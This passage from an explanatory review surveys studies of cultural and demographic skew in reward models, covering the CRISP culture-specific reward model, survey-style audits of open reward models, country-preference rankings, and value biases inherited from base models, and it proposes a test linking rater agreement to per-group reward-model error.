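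Guo and colleagues also tested models that other developers had trained further on Japanese text. For Llama, this extra training improved the score on the Japanese questions much more than training on Japanese raters' preferences did. The extra text alone raised the score from 2.63 to 5.69, and preference training then raised it to 6.01. Preference training on the original Llama raised it only to 3.11.

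### A reward model for 19 cultures

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge whether behaviour suits a particular culture. They took 1,629 norms from existing collections and had language models turn them into scenarios that don't state the norm. In one scenario, colleagues at a German workplace give someone a farewell present, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models gave a higher score to a polite reply that suggested thanking everyone and opening it later in private, while the new model gave a higher score to a reply that suggested opening it at once.

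The training labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm and scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers turned the scores into pairs and trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

They tested the result with best-of-N sampling. On their own benchmark, responses picked at random scored 3.60 on average. Picking from 16 candidates with their reward model raised this to 3.92, compared with 3.83 for the best general reward model, which was more than 17 times larger. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark by some of the same researchers, responses picked at random scored 56.9 and those picked by the new model scored 60.2. All seven general reward models did worse than random selection, and each did worse with 16 candidates than with 8. A general preference for polite responses, as in the German example, could produce this pattern.

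Reinforcement learning with the new reward model had more mixed results. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot's score rose from 3.27 to 3.69 on the researchers' own benchmark and from 56.2 to 57.6 on CultureForest. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot improved on the researchers' benchmark but not on CultureForest.

The researchers' own benchmark favours their model somewhat, because GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training data and scored the test. Alpha was 0.70 between human judges and 0.73 between human judges and GPT, so GPT was about as good a judge as another person. But the judges assessed how well a response followed a norm, and nobody from the 19 cultures supplied the preference labels. The labels treat the norm as fact, so a German who would rather open the present at home counts as wrong, and cross-group agreement can't detect disagreement about the norm.

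### Turning rewards into survey answers

In an audit, a researcher examines a finished reward model without retraining it. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models by treating them as survey respondents. The method scores every possible answer to a survey question and converts the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers)

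With only two answers, the softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a survey asks how much religion comforts the bereaved, and a reward model scores "little", "some" and "much" at 0, 1 and 2. The softmax converts these scores to shares of 9%, 24% and 67%.

Elle then compares these shares with a group's real answers. If answers have an order, the distance between two distributions is the smallest amount of movement, counted in steps along the scale, that would turn one into the other. For a question with N answers,

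alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1)

If devout people answer 10%, 20% and 70%, the distance is 0.04 and alignment is 0.98. If secular people answer 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is 1.08 and alignment is 0.46. Elle averaged such alignment values over 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, for 60 groups of Americans, and made a similar comparison with PRISM.

Overall alignment with people depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups by alignment tended to be similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on the Pew questions. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower.

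The models' rankings of groups agreed most for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and less for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). For citizenship, agreement was only 0.05. There are just two groups to rank, citizens and non-citizens, so any two models' rankings are either identical or opposite, and a five-to-two split among the seven models would give 0.05.

The common ranking is suggestive, but it may partly come from the method, because the shares depend on the size of the score gaps. If all the scores in the example doubled, the share of "much" would rise to 87% and alignment with devout people would fall to 0.87, even though best-of-N sampling would still select the same responses. A model that gave every answer nearly the same score would appear closest to whichever group's answers were most evenly spread. Several models with small gaps would therefore rank groups alike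 even if they favored different answers. Elle could test for this by adding an imaginary model that scores all answers equally.

The seven models are also not fully independent, since three came from the OpenAssistant project. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Elle also tried to shift the models towards particular groups by adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer that revealed the person's background. The effects were small, and the models usually matched a group better without the added text. A developer therefore can't expect to correct a skewed reward model by describing the user.

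Other audits compare reward scores directly. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports that average rewards differed significantly between demographic groups in every reward model tested, though the gaps were smaller in two of the best-performing models. Average scores are harder to interpret than survey answers because they can also reflect differences in the texts being scored.

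### Opinions about countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had already audited Starling, one of the reward models in Elle's audit, in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they had Starling score 181 answers, each naming a different country, and then they averaged each country's rank over all the questions. The United States had the second-highest average rank, behind Morocco.

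Ryan and colleagues compared the order of 19 of the countries with Gallup polls of how Americans view them. The rank correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll. Britain, Canada and Japan came near the top of both lists, and North Korea came last.

Starling's preference labels came from GPT-4 rather than American raters. The opinions may not be specifically American, since people in many other countries might also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom. Comparing the opinions with polls from India or Brazil would help settle this.

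The skew also didn't carry over to the chatbot trained with Starling's scores, which ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that reward models have little influence on how a chatbot handles subjects that don't come up during training. An audit can therefore find a real bias in a reward model even if that bias has little effect on what users see.

### Tracing skew to its source

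Suppose an audit finds that a reward model scores practical advice 2 points above a prayer in conversations about grief. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means about 88% of people should prefer the advice. The same scores could arise in three ways. Perhaps 88% of the raters did prefer the advice. The base model may have learned to favour advice from its pretraining text, before it was trained on any preference labels. Or the candidate responses may have included so few prayers that the raters had little chance to show what they wanted.

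The base model can substantially influence a reward model's scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

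The same pattern appeared across ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively highly, while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

To confirm the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both base models with identical labels and settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With a larger dataset, the two came close together after roughly 100,000 preference pairs, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. The test is narrow because it uses only one-word answers, but it shows that identical labels can produce reward models with different values.

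Skew can also enter during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers, usually before preference training. Ryan and colleagues tested models on transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. The base models did about equally well on all three. In one case, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Preference training afterwards had a much smaller effect.

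Researchers can identify a source of skew in a reward model by varying it and keeping everything else the same. Ali and colleagues varied the raters, and Christian and colleagues varied the base model. Community Alignment varied the candidate responses and had GPT-4o label them all by the same rule. Each experiment shows that the factor it varied can matter, but not how much that factor contributed to the skew in any other reward model.

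A developer who has the labels can do an easier check, comparing the reward model's scores with the raters' choices on the same held-out pairs. If 60% of the raters chose advice over prayer, the two responses' scores should differ by about 0.4, so the raters' average preference can't account for most of a 2-point gap. If 88% chose advice, a 2-point gap matches the labels, and the next step is to ask who the raters were and which responses they saw. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can't compare its scores with the labels.

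### The untested link between agreement and error

A brief search found no study that measures cross-group agreement on pairwise preference labels and then tests whether it predicts a reward model's errors for each group, though one may exist. Of the closest studies found, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) extends the Bradley-Terry model with adjustments for a rater's age, ethnicity and politics, but uses it to rank chatbots. *PAFO* (2026) takes a reward model trained on everyone's labels and trains it further on a minority's labels. The developer must already know which group needs a separate model, which an agreement check might reveal.

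If a reward model always ranks responses as the majority does, its accuracy on a minority's labels equals the rate at which minority raters agree with the majority's choice. For example, if two groups are each unanimous and their cross-group alpha is 0.2 under random names, the model is 60% accurate for the minority. Real reward models may depart from this because the base model and what the network learns from similar prompts also influence their rankings, but it is unknown by how much.

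Community Alignment could support a first test because it has shared prompts and information about the raters. Researchers could use half of the shared prompts to measure how often each group agrees with the other raters in the same country. They could then train a reward model on the data outside the shared prompts and measure its accuracy for each group on the other half. They would also need to measure agreement within each group, to allow for inconsistent raters. Repeating the training with a second base model would show whether the relationship between agreement and accuracy depends on the labels alone.
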